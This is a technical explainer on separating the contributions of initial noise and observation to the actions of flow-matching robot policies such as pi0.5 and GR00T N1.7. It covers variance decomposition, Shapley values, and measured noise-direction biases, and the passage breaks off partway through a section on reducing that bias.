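# Separating the effects of initial noise and observation on a robot's action

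## How does a robot policy turn observations and random noise into an action?

A robot policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps an observation, o, to the robot's next action. The observation consists of the camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's joints. Many current policies also take in a set of random numbers, called the initial noise, z, and refine them step by step into an action, a technique better known from image generation. Such a policy can produce different actions from the same observation, so explaining an action requires accounting for both o and z.

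### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies come from imitation learning. People steer a robot through a task many times, and a network learns to reproduce their actions from the accompanying observations. NVIDIA collected 400 such demonstrations in simulation for a tutorial task in which the robot moves an apple onto a plate.

The network usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in a single call. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy for household robots whose chunk holds 50 actions, which the robots carry out at 50 per second. Each action sets 18 or 19 quantities, such as arm joints, grippers and the speed of the base. One call therefore yields at least 900 numbers covering about a second of motion, and the symbol a stands for all of them together. Robots need not use the whole chunk. With the earlier model $\pi_0$,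 robots running at the same rate carried out 25 actions and then called the policy again with fresh noise.

A generative policy is trained to produce a distribution of actions, rather than a single best one, because demonstrators do not always do the same thing in the same situation. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to push a T-shaped block and can go around it on the left or the right. A network trained to predict a single action with the least squared error learns the average of the demonstrated actions, and the average of left and right runs into the block. A generative policy instead learns which actions are likely and draws one of them, although *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) disputes that trained policies keep such alternatives distinct. Smaller differences between demonstrations, such as in speed or exact grip,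 add to the variation the policy learns.

### Flow matching

The method behind most of the recent models is flow matching, which goes back to *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022). Each training example starts from a demonstrated pair of observation and action. The training program draws noise z of the same shape as a, every entry from a standard normal distribution, picks a flow time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

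$$x_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$$

At t = 0 the mix is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the demonstrated action. As t grows, $x_t$ moves in a straight line with constant velocity a − z. The network receives $x_t$, t and o, and training pushes its output $v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$ towards that velocity by minimising the squared error $\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,o) - (a - z)\rVert^2$. (Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, print the target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own rule for generating actions.)

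The network never receives a and z separately, and many different pairs can produce the same mix. The best it can do under squared error is to predict the average velocity over all pairs that fit, as *AREX* (2026) writes it for the general case; for a policy the average also depends on the observation:

$$v^*(x,t,o) = \mathbb{E}[\,a - z \mid x_t = x,\ o\,]$$

At t = 0, $x_t$ is pure noise and carries no information about the action, so the average is $\mathbb{E}[a \mid o] - z$, an arrow from the noise to the mean demonstrated action for that observation. The arrow turns towards particular actions only later, once $x_t$ has moved some way. Black and colleagues trained $\pi_0$ with extra weight on the early, noisy times because they reasoned that an observation narrows down the possible actions far more than a caption narrows down the possible images, which makes the mean action hard to predict.

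To generate an action, the policy draws fresh noise, sets $x_0 = z$ and follows the learned velocity in small straight steps, a procedure known as Euler integration:

$$x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$$

With δ = 0.1, the policy takes ten steps to turn noise into the finished action. $\pi_{0.5}$ and *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) use ten steps. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, reports that four steps worked well on all the robots it covers. The rule for taking each step is called the sampler, and the full series of network evaluations is called the sampling chain.

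Diffusion, which Chi and colleagues brought to robot control before flow matching became common, also starts from Gaussian noise and removes it gradually. Its network predicts the noise in a corrupted action, and the sampler subtracts part of that prediction at each iteration. The basic version also adds new random noise each time, so the starting noise alone no longer determines the action. For physical robots, Chi and colleagues used a faster sampler, DDIM, which took 10 iterations instead of the 100 used in training and reduced the delay to 0.1 seconds. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the random process can be replaced by a deterministic one, an ordinary differential equation whose solutions have the same distribution at every noise level. Flow matching learns a deterministic transformation of this kind directly.

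### One function with two inputs

Euler integration contains no random draw after the first. Pan and colleagues state the consequence outright: the policy is a deterministic function of the initial noise and the observation,

$$a = f(o, z).$$

For a given observation o, the same noise z gives the same action, and a different z generally gives a different one. All the randomness in a call to the policy comes from z, which can be reproduced by storing the seed of the random number generator. The noise is also unrelated to the scene. *World-Calibrated Proposal-to-Action Flow for Vision-Language-Action Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for a better-informed starting point, pointing out that the usual Gaussian source does not depend on what the robot has just done or on what is about to happen.

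One case is simple enough to solve on paper. Let the action be a single number, the sideways position of the gripper in centimetres, and let the demonstrated positions for an observation o follow a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and standard deviation σ(o). The exact velocity, which *AREX* gives for Gaussians of any dimension, is then

$$v(x,t) = \mu + K_t\,(x - t\mu), \qquad K_t = \frac{t\sigma^2 - (1-t)}{(1-t)^2 + t^2\sigma^2}.$$

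The quantity x − tμ measures how far the sample lies from the centre of the distribution at time t. It starts at z, and under this velocity it grows or shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(1-t)^2 + t^2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 at the start and σ at the end. So the exact flow ends at

$$a = \mu(o) + \sigma(o)\,z,$$

which agrees with the endpoint that *Explicit Flow Matching* (2024) derives for a flow between any two one-dimensional Gaussians. With μ = 10 cm and σ = 2 cm, a draw of z = 0.5 gives 11 cm and a draw of z = −1 gives 8 cm. The observation does two jobs in this formula. It sets the centre, and it also sets how much a given piece of noise can shift the action. In a scene where all the demonstrators did the same thing, σ is small and the choice of seed hardly matters.

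A real sampler does not follow the exact flow, and the difference bears on how much the noise counts. From z = 0.5 the first of ten Euler steps has velocity 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and arrives at 1.45; the second arrives at about 2.42. Carried to the end, the ten steps give 10.86 cm, not 11. The same arithmetic for other step counts, always with the exact velocity, looks like this:

| Euler steps | Standard deviation of the action | Action for z = 0.5 |
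|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 10.00 cm |
| 4 | 1.36 cm | 10.68 cm |
| 10 | 1.72 cm | 10.86 cm |
| exact flow | 2 cm | 11.00 cm |

The mean stays at 10 cm throughout, which *Correcting CondOT* (2026) proves for Gaussian flow matching with finitely many steps, but the spread shrinks. A single step lands on the mean whatever the noise was, because the arrow at t = 0 points there. How much the spread shrinks also depends on the scale of the actions. $\pi_{0.5}$ rescales each action dimension to run roughly from −1 to 1. If an observation narrows a dimension to a standard deviation of 0.1 on that scale, ten Euler steps along the exact velocity give a standard deviation of 0.062, and four give 0.028. A trained network only approximates the exact velocity, so these figures are not predictions for any particular robot. But the number of steps is part of the definition of f, because changing it changes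 the action that the same noise produces.

### Where the observation enters

The largest policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies built on a model already trained on images and text. The vision-language backbone processes the observation, and a smaller network, the action expert, receives the current noisy chunk $x_t$ and produces the velocity. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), the backbone of $\pi_{0.5}$ combines an image encoder of 400 million parameters with a language model of 2.6 billion, while the action expert has 300 million.

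The backbone runs once per observation. Each of its layers produces keys and values, the vectors through which other parts of a transformer can read what it has computed. The policy stores these, and the action expert reads them at every sampling step. Reusing them doesn't change the result, because the backbone never attends to the action expert and so its output would be the same at every step. This saves a lot of time. For $\pi_0$, on a consumer graphics card, Black and colleagues measured 46 milliseconds for encoding three images and processing the observation, and 27 milliseconds for all ten passes of the action expert.

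GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April 2026, divides the work in a similar way but connects the parts differently. Its backbone turns images and the instruction into embeddings. A 32-layer action transformer then alternates between layers that read those embeddings and layers in which the parts of the action chunk exchange information. The model runs four sampling steps by default. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, the standard code recomputes keys and values from the stored embeddings at each step, although they do not depend on the flow time, while an optimised version computes them once and reuses them.

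Before it generates any motion, $\pi_{0.5}$ writes a short text naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate". The action then depends on this text instead of the user's original request. If the program picks the words of the text at random, z alone does not account for the variation between runs. Holding the subtask text fixed, as part of o, makes the action a function f(o, z) again.

In both designs, the observation affects every step through the stored output of the backbone, while the noise enters only once, as the starting point. From the first step onwards, $x_t$ depends on both the noise and the observation, because the velocity that moved it depended on $o$. The two contributions cannot be separated by inspecting the model's architecture.

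### Attribution and the two questions

An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. When the parts are the pixels of an image, the scores can be drawn over it as a saliency map, with the pixels that contributed most shown brightest. The output has to be a number, so scoring a robot's action requires first choosing one, such as the sideways position of the gripper at the end of the chunk. One common method compares the actual input with a reference input, say the same image with the cup blanked out, and multiplies the change in each part by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that part. Wulff and Cangelosi apply this method to activations inside the action expert instead of to pixels. With any method, computing a score for f requires values of both z and o.

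We can try to explain either a single action or the policy's distribution of actions. For a single action, the question is why the policy produced it and not another, given the observation and noise of that particular call. For the distribution, the question is what in the observation makes some actions more likely than others across all the noise the policy might have drawn.

Someone diagnosing a failure needs an answer to the first question. Suppose a gripper closed two centimetres beside a cup on one attempt out of twenty. A description of what the policy usually does in that scene may leave out what went wrong, so the investigator needs the noise from that attempt.

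The second question matters to someone checking, before a robot goes into use, that it relies on the right object. Behavioural tests answer it only partly. Black and colleagues put five objects in front of a robot running $\pi_{0.5}$ and told it to move one of them. They placed that object further away than the rest, so that a policy unable to interpret the command would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. Counting correct choices shows that the instruction made a difference, but not which parts of the image or the sentence the action depended on. Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the instruction's influence inside the action experts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. Reversing a direction word such as "left" had a strong effect on both models, while replacing the named object with one that was not in the scene had comparatively little.

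## Can an action be divided into a share from the observation and a share from the noise?

An action can be divided into shares if the observation and the noise make separate contributions that add up to it. In the one-number example, a = μ(o) + σ(o)z, the contributions are not separate, because the observation sets both the centre μ and the factor σ that multiplies the noise z. Researchers who analyse randomised computer simulations, such as epidemic models, had the same problem, and most of the relevant mathematics comes from their field, sensitivity analysis.

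### One action compared with a reference

A single action has no shares until there is something to compare it with. Take as the reference an observation with μ = 0 and σ = 1, together with noise z = 0, which gives the action 0. In the call that needs explaining, μ = 2, σ = 3 and z = 1, so the action is 5. The observation's part of this change depends on which input changes first:

| Order of the change | Due to the observation | Due to the noise |
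|---|---|---|
| Observation first | 2 | 3 |
| Noise first | 4 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders | 3 | 2 |

With the observation first, the action moves from 0 to 2, and the new noise then takes it to 5. With the noise first, the action moves to 1 and the new observation adds the remaining 4. The gap of 2 between the orders is the interaction. Raising σ from 1 to 3 has no effect while z is zero, and it adds 2 once z is 1. For any policy and any reference (o₀, z₀), the interaction is

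$$f(o,z) - f(o,z_0) - f(o_0,z) + f(o_0,z_0).$$

*The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) writes a change of this kind as the effect of changing each input alone plus the interaction, here 2 + 1 + 2. The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what several players earn together. It averages each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. The paper proves that this rule gives each input its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

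The rules that define the Shapley value require the equal split. The scores must add up to the whole change, an input that never makes a difference must get zero, and inputs with interchangeable roles must get equal scores. If the change is a sum of several parts, each input's score must be the sum of its scores for those parts. The interaction of 2 appears only when both inputs have changed, so their roles in it are interchangeable and each gets 1. This split is a convention that the policy does not determine. Someone could assign the whole interaction to the observation, arguing that σ is a property of the scene, and still describe the same policy.

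The answer also depends on the reference. If the reference noise is −1 instead of 0, the reference action is −1 and the change to explain is 6. The new observation alone now makes no difference, since 2 − 3 is also −1, while the new noise alone adds 2. The interaction is 4, and the Shapley values are 2 for the observation and 4 for the noise. The policy practically never starts near z = 0, so zero is not a neutral reference. A chunk of 900 numbers starts from 900 random numbers, and a typical draw lies about 30 units from zero.

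In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Lewontin (1974) objected to dividing an effect into shares from genes and environment. If two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each of them laid. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick cannot tell us how much of the wall is due to each man. Lewontin concluded that nobody can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event when those causes interact. This objection does not apply when the effects are additive. If σ is 1 in both observations, the example gives 2 to the observation and 1 to the noise in either order. When σ differs, the Shapley figures still correctly divide the difference between two calls, but they do not measure two separate parts of the action.

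### Variation over many contexts

Scientists commonly respond to this problem by dividing up variation instead. Let the context vary over some set of situations, and let the policy draw its noise independently of the context. The law of total variance then says

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid o]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o)\big].$$

Averaging the action over the noise gives one average per context, and the variance of those averages is the first term, the observation effect. The other term is the within-context variance, which is the variance across seeds in each context, averaged over contexts. For a = μ + σz, the observation effect is Var(μ) and the within-context variance is E[σ²].

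The observation effect measures only how much the mean action changes with the observation, so it can miss changes in the spread of actions. Zhu and Sudret (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, analyse a toy simulator, Y = X₁ + X₂Z, in which X₁ corresponds to μ and X₂ to σ. All three variables are independent and standard normal. X₁ accounts for half the variance of Y. X₂ accounts for none on its own, although it alone determines how widely Y varies from run to run. Likewise, if a robot policy's actions were nearly constant in one scene and erratic in another, but had the same mean in both, the observation effect would be zero. Mazo (2024), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, lists the restriction to variance as one of the limits of the standard theory. Other methods, including those in *Global sensitivity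 analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020), compare whole output distributions instead.

The within-context variance can be divided further if the noise counts as an input in its own right. The tool is the functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, which writes the policy as a sum of four parts:

$$f(o,z) = m + g(o) + h(z) + r(o,z)$$

Here m is the overall mean action. The function g(o) is the mean action in context o minus m, and h(z) is the mean action for noise z, taken over all contexts, minus m. The remainder r(o, z) is whatever the other three parts leave over. Because the policy draws z independently of o, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to Var(a). The variance of g is the observation effect, the variance of h is the noise main effect, and the variance of r is the interaction. In the one-number example,

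$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = (\mathbb{E}[\sigma])^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}(\sigma),$$

and the two add up to E[σ²], as they must. If the noise counts equally in every context, there is no interaction.

Dividing each of these variances by Var(a) gives the Sobol indices, the usual way to report the result as percentages. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains that an input also has a total index, which adds every interaction involving the input to its main effect. With only two inputs, the total index of the noise is the within-context variance divided by Var(a).

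Analysts of simulations often use a "seed variable" as an input that represents all the randomness in a run, an approach that *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) reviews. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) objects that a seed is an imagined input with no meaningful notion of distance. This is true of the seed number, since seeds 4 and 5 produce unrelated noise. It applies less to z, a list of real numbers, because small changes in z normally produce small changes in the action. In either case, the averages in the functional ANOVA do not need a notion of distance.

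Dividing an action into these shares requires the initial noise z to be independent of the observation. A policy proposed by He and colleagues starts from noise informed by what the robot has just done, so z depends on the situation. The law of total variance still holds there, but the four-part sum no longer cleanly separates the effects of noise and observation. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that, in general, Sobol indices can't be interpreted as separate effects and interactions when the inputs are dependent.

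An action chunk also contains hundreds of numbers. *Exploiting deterministic algorithms to perform global sensitivity analysis* (Kouye, Mazo and colleagues, 2022) uses aggregated indices for such outputs, adding up each variance component over all the numbers before dividing by the total variance. For a robot, the analyst has to choose a common scale first, because measuring the gripper's position in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million and can make it dominate the indices over the joint angles.

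### Estimating the parts from a grid

All three variances can be estimated by running the policy on every combination of a set of contexts and a stored set of noise draws. The results form a grid with one row for each noise draw and one column for each context. Each column's mean minus the overall mean estimates the effect of that context, and each row's mean minus the overall mean estimates the effect of that noise draw. The interaction is what remains in each cell after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. Every context must use the same noise draws, because otherwise a row would mix different draws and its mean would not estimate the effect of any one of them.

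Wang (2026), in *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact*, built grids like this for $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation. The measured output was the boundary gap, or how much more abruptly the motion changes between chunks than within them. In part of one grid, with eight noises and six contexts, the context means range from 0.027 to 0.188, while the noise means range only from 0.099 to 0.116. The context means account for 73% of the variance among the 48 values, the noise means for less than 1%, and the interaction for 26%.

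The noise mattered more than its small main effect suggests, because its influence changed direction between contexts. One of the eight draws produced the largest gap in each of the first two contexts (0.255 and 0.280) and the smallest in each of the last two (0.009 and 0.020), so its effect almost disappears when averaged over all six. Six contexts are enough to show that effects can cancel in this way, but far too few to characterise the policy.

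Raw percentages from a grid need a correction because averaging a few runs doesn't remove all the randomness. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) gives the formula for K independent runs per input: the variance of the averages equals the true input variance plus 1/K of the average variance between runs of the same input. If the observation effect is 1 and the within-context variance is 1.25, five seeds per context will on average give an estimate of 1.25, which is 0.25 too high. Using the same noise draws in every context reduces the error, because the noise main effect then shifts all the context means equally and only the interaction inflates the differences between them. With an interaction of 0.25, the excess falls to 0.05.

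The noise means need the same correction, since each still contains some interaction from the contexts it averages over. In the 48 values from Wang's grid, the noise means vary less than we would expect from the interaction alone, so the corrected estimate of the noise main effect is zero.

More seeds per context reduce the correction but leave fewer calls for new contexts. *A tradeoff between explorations and repetitions* proves that estimates from uncorrected averages stay biased, even with unlimited computing, if the number of repeats grows too slowly compared with the number of inputs. *Asymptotic control of the mean-squared error for Monte Carlo sensitivity index estimators* (2022) derives a rule for dividing a fixed budget between repeats and inputs, and gives an algorithm that adapts to how random the model is.

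Sometimes the noise is unavailable, for instance when a robot's logs contain its actions but not its seeds. Zhu and Sudret note that an analyst who cannot control the randomness cannot estimate any index that treats it as a separate input. The analyst can still use repeated runs in the same context to estimate the observation effect and the within-context variance.

### Identical behaviour, different percentages

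Suppose there are two equally likely observations. In the first, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5; in the second, μ = −1 and σ = 1.5. The observation effect is Var(μ) = 1. The mean of σ is 1, so the noise main effect is 1² = 1. The interaction is Var(σ) = 0.25. These sum to the total variance, 2.25.

Adding a line of code that multiplies the noise by −1 whenever the robot is in the second situation makes the policy compute −1 − 1.5z there. The normal distribution is symmetric, so −z is exactly as likely as z, and the actions in the second situation have the same distribution as before. If the noise is fresh in every call, no one could detect the change by watching the robot. But the average of the two factors that multiply z is now (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5, so the noise main effect falls to 0.25 and the interaction rises to 1.

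Intermediate values are possible too. If the noise consists of two independent numbers, and the policy uses one in the first situation and the other in the second, the distributions are again unchanged and the within-context variance splits evenly.

| How the policy uses the noise | Observation effect | Noise main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign in both situations | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
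| Opposite signs | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| A separate number for each situation | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

What the noise main effect measures is whether the same noise does similar things in different contexts. It equals the covariance between two actions that share their noise but come from two independently drawn contexts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(o,z),\, f(o',z)\big)$$

The distributions of actions in each context determine the observation effect and the within-context variance, but not this covariance. Dividing the within-context variance into a noise main effect and an interaction also requires the noise-to-action maps.

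A randomised simulator can be written in many ways as a deterministic function of its inputs and some random numbers. Kouye and colleagues proved that the main effects of the inputs and the total index of the randomness are the same for every such function, while the main effect of the randomness and the total indices of the inputs generally depend on which function is used. In their smallest example, the input X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise Z is standard normal. The outputs XZ and X²Z have the same distribution for either value of X, but the main effect of the noise accounts for none of the variance of XZ and all of the variance of X²Z.

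They also tested it on a model of SARS-CoV-2 spreading through a population of 2,005, using three exact simulation algorithms that use random numbers differently. For the time until the epidemic died out, the total index of the randomness agreed across the algorithms, as it had to. The strength of the interactions differed, and was greatest with the Modified Next Reaction algorithm. They advise choosing the algorithm cautiously and in consultation with epidemiologists.

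A trained robot policy has a fixed map from noise to action, so its noise main effect can be measured. In one dimension, exact flow matching rules out the sign flip because its paths cannot cross, so a larger noise value always gives a larger action. With hundreds of dimensions, many maps give the same action distributions, since the noise can be rotated by a different angle for each observation without changing any of them. Exact flow matching still determines a single map, because its velocity depends only on the demonstrations and the kind of noise. But real networks only approximate that velocity, and other samplers or training methods can lead to other maps. Two policies with the same action distributions can therefore have different noise main effects, and comparing observations under matched noise can give different answers for them.

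The Shapley value does not solve this problem. When it divides variance between two inputs, each gets its main effect plus half of the interaction. Zhao, Xie and Luo (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Policy-Augmented Graphical Hybrid Models with Shapley Value Estimation*, apply Shapley scores to drug manufacturing and count random factors as inputs alongside the parameters of the control policy. In the two-situation example, the observation and the noise each get 1.125, or 50%. After the sign flip, the observation gets 1.5 (67%) and the noise gets 0.75 (33%), although the robot behaves as it did before.

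### The percentages depend on the contexts

Relabelling the noise doesn't change the observation effect, but selecting different contexts does. In the example, the observation effect is 1 out of a total variance of 2.25, or 44%. If the situation with σ = 1.5 makes up nine tenths of the contexts instead of half, the observation effect drops to 0.36 and the within-context variance rises to 2.05. The observation's share is then 15%, even though the policy is the same. Moving the two means further apart, to 3 and −3, with equal weights again, raises the share to 88%. The observation's share will therefore tend to be larger on a test set with a few widely different tasks than on one with near-identical scenes from one task.

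Lewontin criticized heritability, the share of variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. He called the analysis of variance local because its result depends on the genes and environments in the population sampled. A small genetic share can mean that genes have little influence on the trait, or only that the individuals sampled are genetically similar. Similarly, a small observation effect can come from a policy that makes little use of its camera images or from a test set in which the images vary little.

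He also warned against reading a share as the amount of variance that would disappear if one cause were held fixed. The observation effect of 1 means that fixing the context lowers the variance by 1 on average, from 2.25 to 1.25. Fixing it at the situation with σ = 0.5 lowers the variance to 0.25, but fixing it at the one with σ = 1.5 keeps the variance at 2.25. For some policies, fixing the context at certain situations would increase the variance.

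In real rollouts, the noise in each call is independent of the current observation, but noise in earlier calls partly determines the robot's position and therefore its camera image. An analysis of single calls attributes that influence to the observation. For example, if the first few noise draws make the robot drift left, its later observations will change, and its actions will change in response.

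These percentages don't apply to a single action. The four-part sum does assign numbers to individual calls, but they don't explain the action, because they also depend on how the policy uses noise in situations the robot was not in. For example, in the situation with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, a draw of z = 3 gives the action 2.5. In the original policy, the overall mean is 0, the observation part is 1, the noise part is 3 and the interaction part is −1.5. If the sign of σ is flipped in the other situation, the same call still gives 2.5, but the noise part becomes −1.5 and the interaction part becomes 3. The noise part changes sign even though the observation, the noise, the action and the policy's response in this situation are all the same.

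## How far does the noise move the action, and is the effect the same in every scene?

Two sets of measurements from 2026 appear to conflict on whether a given noise has the same effect in different scenes. Wang ran $\pi_{0.5}$ with the same 16 noises in 192 contexts and found almost no effect that held across contexts. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *ε̃*, ran $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 with 64 noises on 120 inputs and found that a noise pushed the robot in much the same direction whatever the input. Most of the disagreement probably comes from a difference in what they measured. Wang measured how rough the transition was from one action chunk to the next, while Lee and colleagues measured the direction in which the whole chunk shifted.

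### The jolt between two chunks

In Wang's simulations the robot carried out five actions from each chunk and then called the policy again. A new chunk rarely continues the old one exactly, and the mismatch shows up as jerk:

$$j_k = \lVert a_k - 2a_{k-1} + a_{k-2} \rVert$$

Here $a_k$ is the k-th action the robot carries out. The jerk is zero when the actions change at a steady rate. The boundary gap is the mean jerk over the first two actions of a new chunk minus the mean over the three that follow. Wang used only the first boundary after each context, because at later boundaries drift and contact with objects obscure the effect of the noise.

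Rough transitions are associated with failure. In a task where the robot opens a drawer and puts a bowl inside, a version of the gap averaged over whole episodes was 0.341 in failed attempts and 0.102 in successful ones.

On the same task, Wang tried 24 noises in each of 16 contexts. The standard deviation of the gap within a context averaged 0.040 and reached 0.097 in the most sensitive context. Every boundary involves two chunks, each with its own noise. Varying only the old chunk's noise gave a standard deviation of 0.030, and varying only the new chunk's noise gave 0.040. Ten samples per condition are too few to rank the two, but neither noise is negligible.

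Wang also tested whether the gap can be raised or lowered in a controlled way. In each of four contexts from another task, he tried 12 random noise directions, picked the one that changed the jolt most, and moved the noise along it step by step. The gap rose almost linearly with the size of the move, with a mean correlation of 0.968. For the jerk of the new chunk's first action alone, the correlation was 0.904. The response became less linear towards the ends of the range. On a physical robot arm, the correlation was also 0.968 in the single context tested. Wang selected these directions for their strong effect, so a typical direction may do much less. He also selected them separately for each context, so it is unclear whether one direction would work in every context.

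The large grid answers that more directly. It combined 192 contexts from one simulated task with 16 shared noises, 3,072 runs in all, and divided the variance of the gap as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of the raw gap | Share after subtracting each context's reference gap |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 59.1% | 49.1% |
| Noise main effect | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Interaction | 39.4% | 49.1% |

The reference gap is the gap that a fixed reference noise produced in the same context. In the raw figures, noise accounts for about 41% of the variance through its main effect and the interaction, but only about a thirtieth of that is the main effect, which the contexts share. Sampling error changes this little. If noise had no main effect, the interaction would still produce about 0.2% in the noise means, which is less than the measured main effect, so the true main effect is probably small but not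 zero.

The noise with the lowest average gap was the best of the 16 in only 6 of 192 contexts (3.1%), while a noise picked at random would be the best in about 12. The mean gap was 0.087 when the noise with the lowest average was used everywhere and 0.005 when the best noise was used for each context. Some of this improvement comes from choosing the lowest of 16 values after seeing them all. But Wang also trained a model to choose a noise from the context, and on contexts it had not seen, its mean gap over five splits of the data was 0.052, against 0.076 for the fixed choice. The interaction between noise and context is therefore at least partly predictable from the scene.

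### A push in the same direction

Lee and colleagues ran each policy many times on the same input, averaged the resulting action chunks, and recorded each chunk's deviation from that average. A given noise tended to produce deviations in similar directions under different images and instructions. Changing the noise from z to −z reversed the deviation almost exactly.

They traced the direction to the temporal mean of the noise. Suppose the noise is a table with one row for each of the H actions in the chunk and one column for each quantity the action sets, such as sideways movement. The temporal mean averages each column:

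$$\bar z = \tfrac{1}{H}\, z^\top \mathbf{1}$$

The random numbers have mean zero, but an average of ten of them is rarely zero. One draw may have slightly more positive than negative numbers in the sideways column, and that imbalance stays the same whatever is in the camera image.

To explain why such a surplus should survive sampling, Lee and colleagues assume that for each observation the demonstrated chunks follow a normal distribution. The columns are independent of each other, and all have the same covariance matrix Σ(o) between action steps. Exact flow matching then gives

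$$a = \mu(o) + \Sigma(o)^{1/2} z,$$

which extends the one-number formula μ + σz to a whole chunk. The directional bias b is the deviation from μ(o), averaged over the steps of the chunk:

$$b(o,z) = \tfrac{1}{H}\,(a-\mu(o))^\top \mathbf{1} = \tfrac{1}{H}\, z^\top \Sigma(o)^{1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

Any noise is the sum of its temporal mean, repeated at every step, and a remainder that averages to zero over the chunk. The remainder is independent of the temporal mean, so across all noises with the same $\bar z$ its contribution cancels. What is left is

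$$\mathbb{E}[\,b \mid \bar z, o\,] = g(o)\,\bar z, \qquad g(o) = \tfrac{1}{H}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma(o)^{1/2}\mathbf{1} > 0.$$

The gain g(o) is always positive because a covariance matrix of this kind has a positive definite square root. So on average the chunk moves in the direction of the temporal mean $\bar z$ in every scene, but how strongly it responds depends on the scene.

For example, suppose a chunk has two actions, each with standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the noise is 1.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second, its temporal mean is 0.5. The square root of the covariance matrix multiplies this mean by $\sqrt{1.9}$, about 1.38, and the difference between the two noise values by $\sqrt{0.1}$, about 0.32, so the actions deviate by about 1.0 and 0.4. Both move up, even though the second noise value is negative, because neighbouring actions in a smooth motion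 tend to deviate together.

Trained networks only approximate this formula, so Lee and colleagues checked it against the three policies. They averaged the bias of each noise over the 120 inputs and compared its direction with that of $\bar z$. A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are unrelated. Averaged over the 64 noises, the cosine was highest for $\pi_0$, at 0.98, with $\pi_{0.5}$ close behind at 0.96 and GR00T N1.7 lower, at 0.87. Averaging over inputs removes whatever is peculiar to one scene, which favours agreement. The cosines for single calls, without that averaging, are still high:

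| Policy and data | Actions per chunk | Cosine for single calls | Noise-driven variation in the temporal mean of the actions | Same figure if no pattern over time were favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO | 10 | 0.88 | 77% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 40 | 0.89 | 29% | 2.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, Fractal | 40 | 0.96 | 5% | 2.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, Bridge | 40 | 0.91 | 4% | 2.5% |

LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks, and Fractal and Bridge are collections of demonstrations on physical robots. The cosines are similar in all four rows, but they describe different shares of the variation. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO, the noise mostly shifts the whole chunk. For GR00T N1.7 on Fractal and Bridge, at least 95% of the effect consists of other changes, such as moving faster early in the chunk and slower later, and these cosines don't measure whether those changes are similar across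 scenes.

*Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (Ni, Zhao and Song, 2026) and other work on choosing a policy's noise are relevant to the same question. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the flow backwards from a desired action to find a noise that would produce it. These noises varied less over the chunk than random ones do. Replacing each with its average over the chunk, repeated at every step, raised success on LIBERO about as much as the recovered noises did, which directly supports the role of the temporal mean.

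### Removing the push

Lee and colleagues went on to reduce the bias, and they used two measures to follow the result:

$$M = \mathbb{E}_{o,z}\,\lVert f(o,z) - \bar f(o)\rVert^2, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_z\,\mathbb{E}_{o\neq o'}\cos\big(b(o,z),\, b(o',z)\big)$$

M measures how far chunks are from the average chunk $\bar f(o)$ for the same observation. It is the within-context variance, summed over all the numbers in the chunk. C uses a cosine to compare the biases that one noise produces under two different observations. It resembles the covariance that defines the noise main effect, but it ignores how large the biases are.

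One correction acts during training. It gives the network two noisy versions of the same demonstrated action, made with z and −z at the same flow time, and penalises any difference between the finished actions the network predicts from them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AC} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat a(z) - \hat a(-z)\rVert^2, \qquad \hat a = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,o)$$

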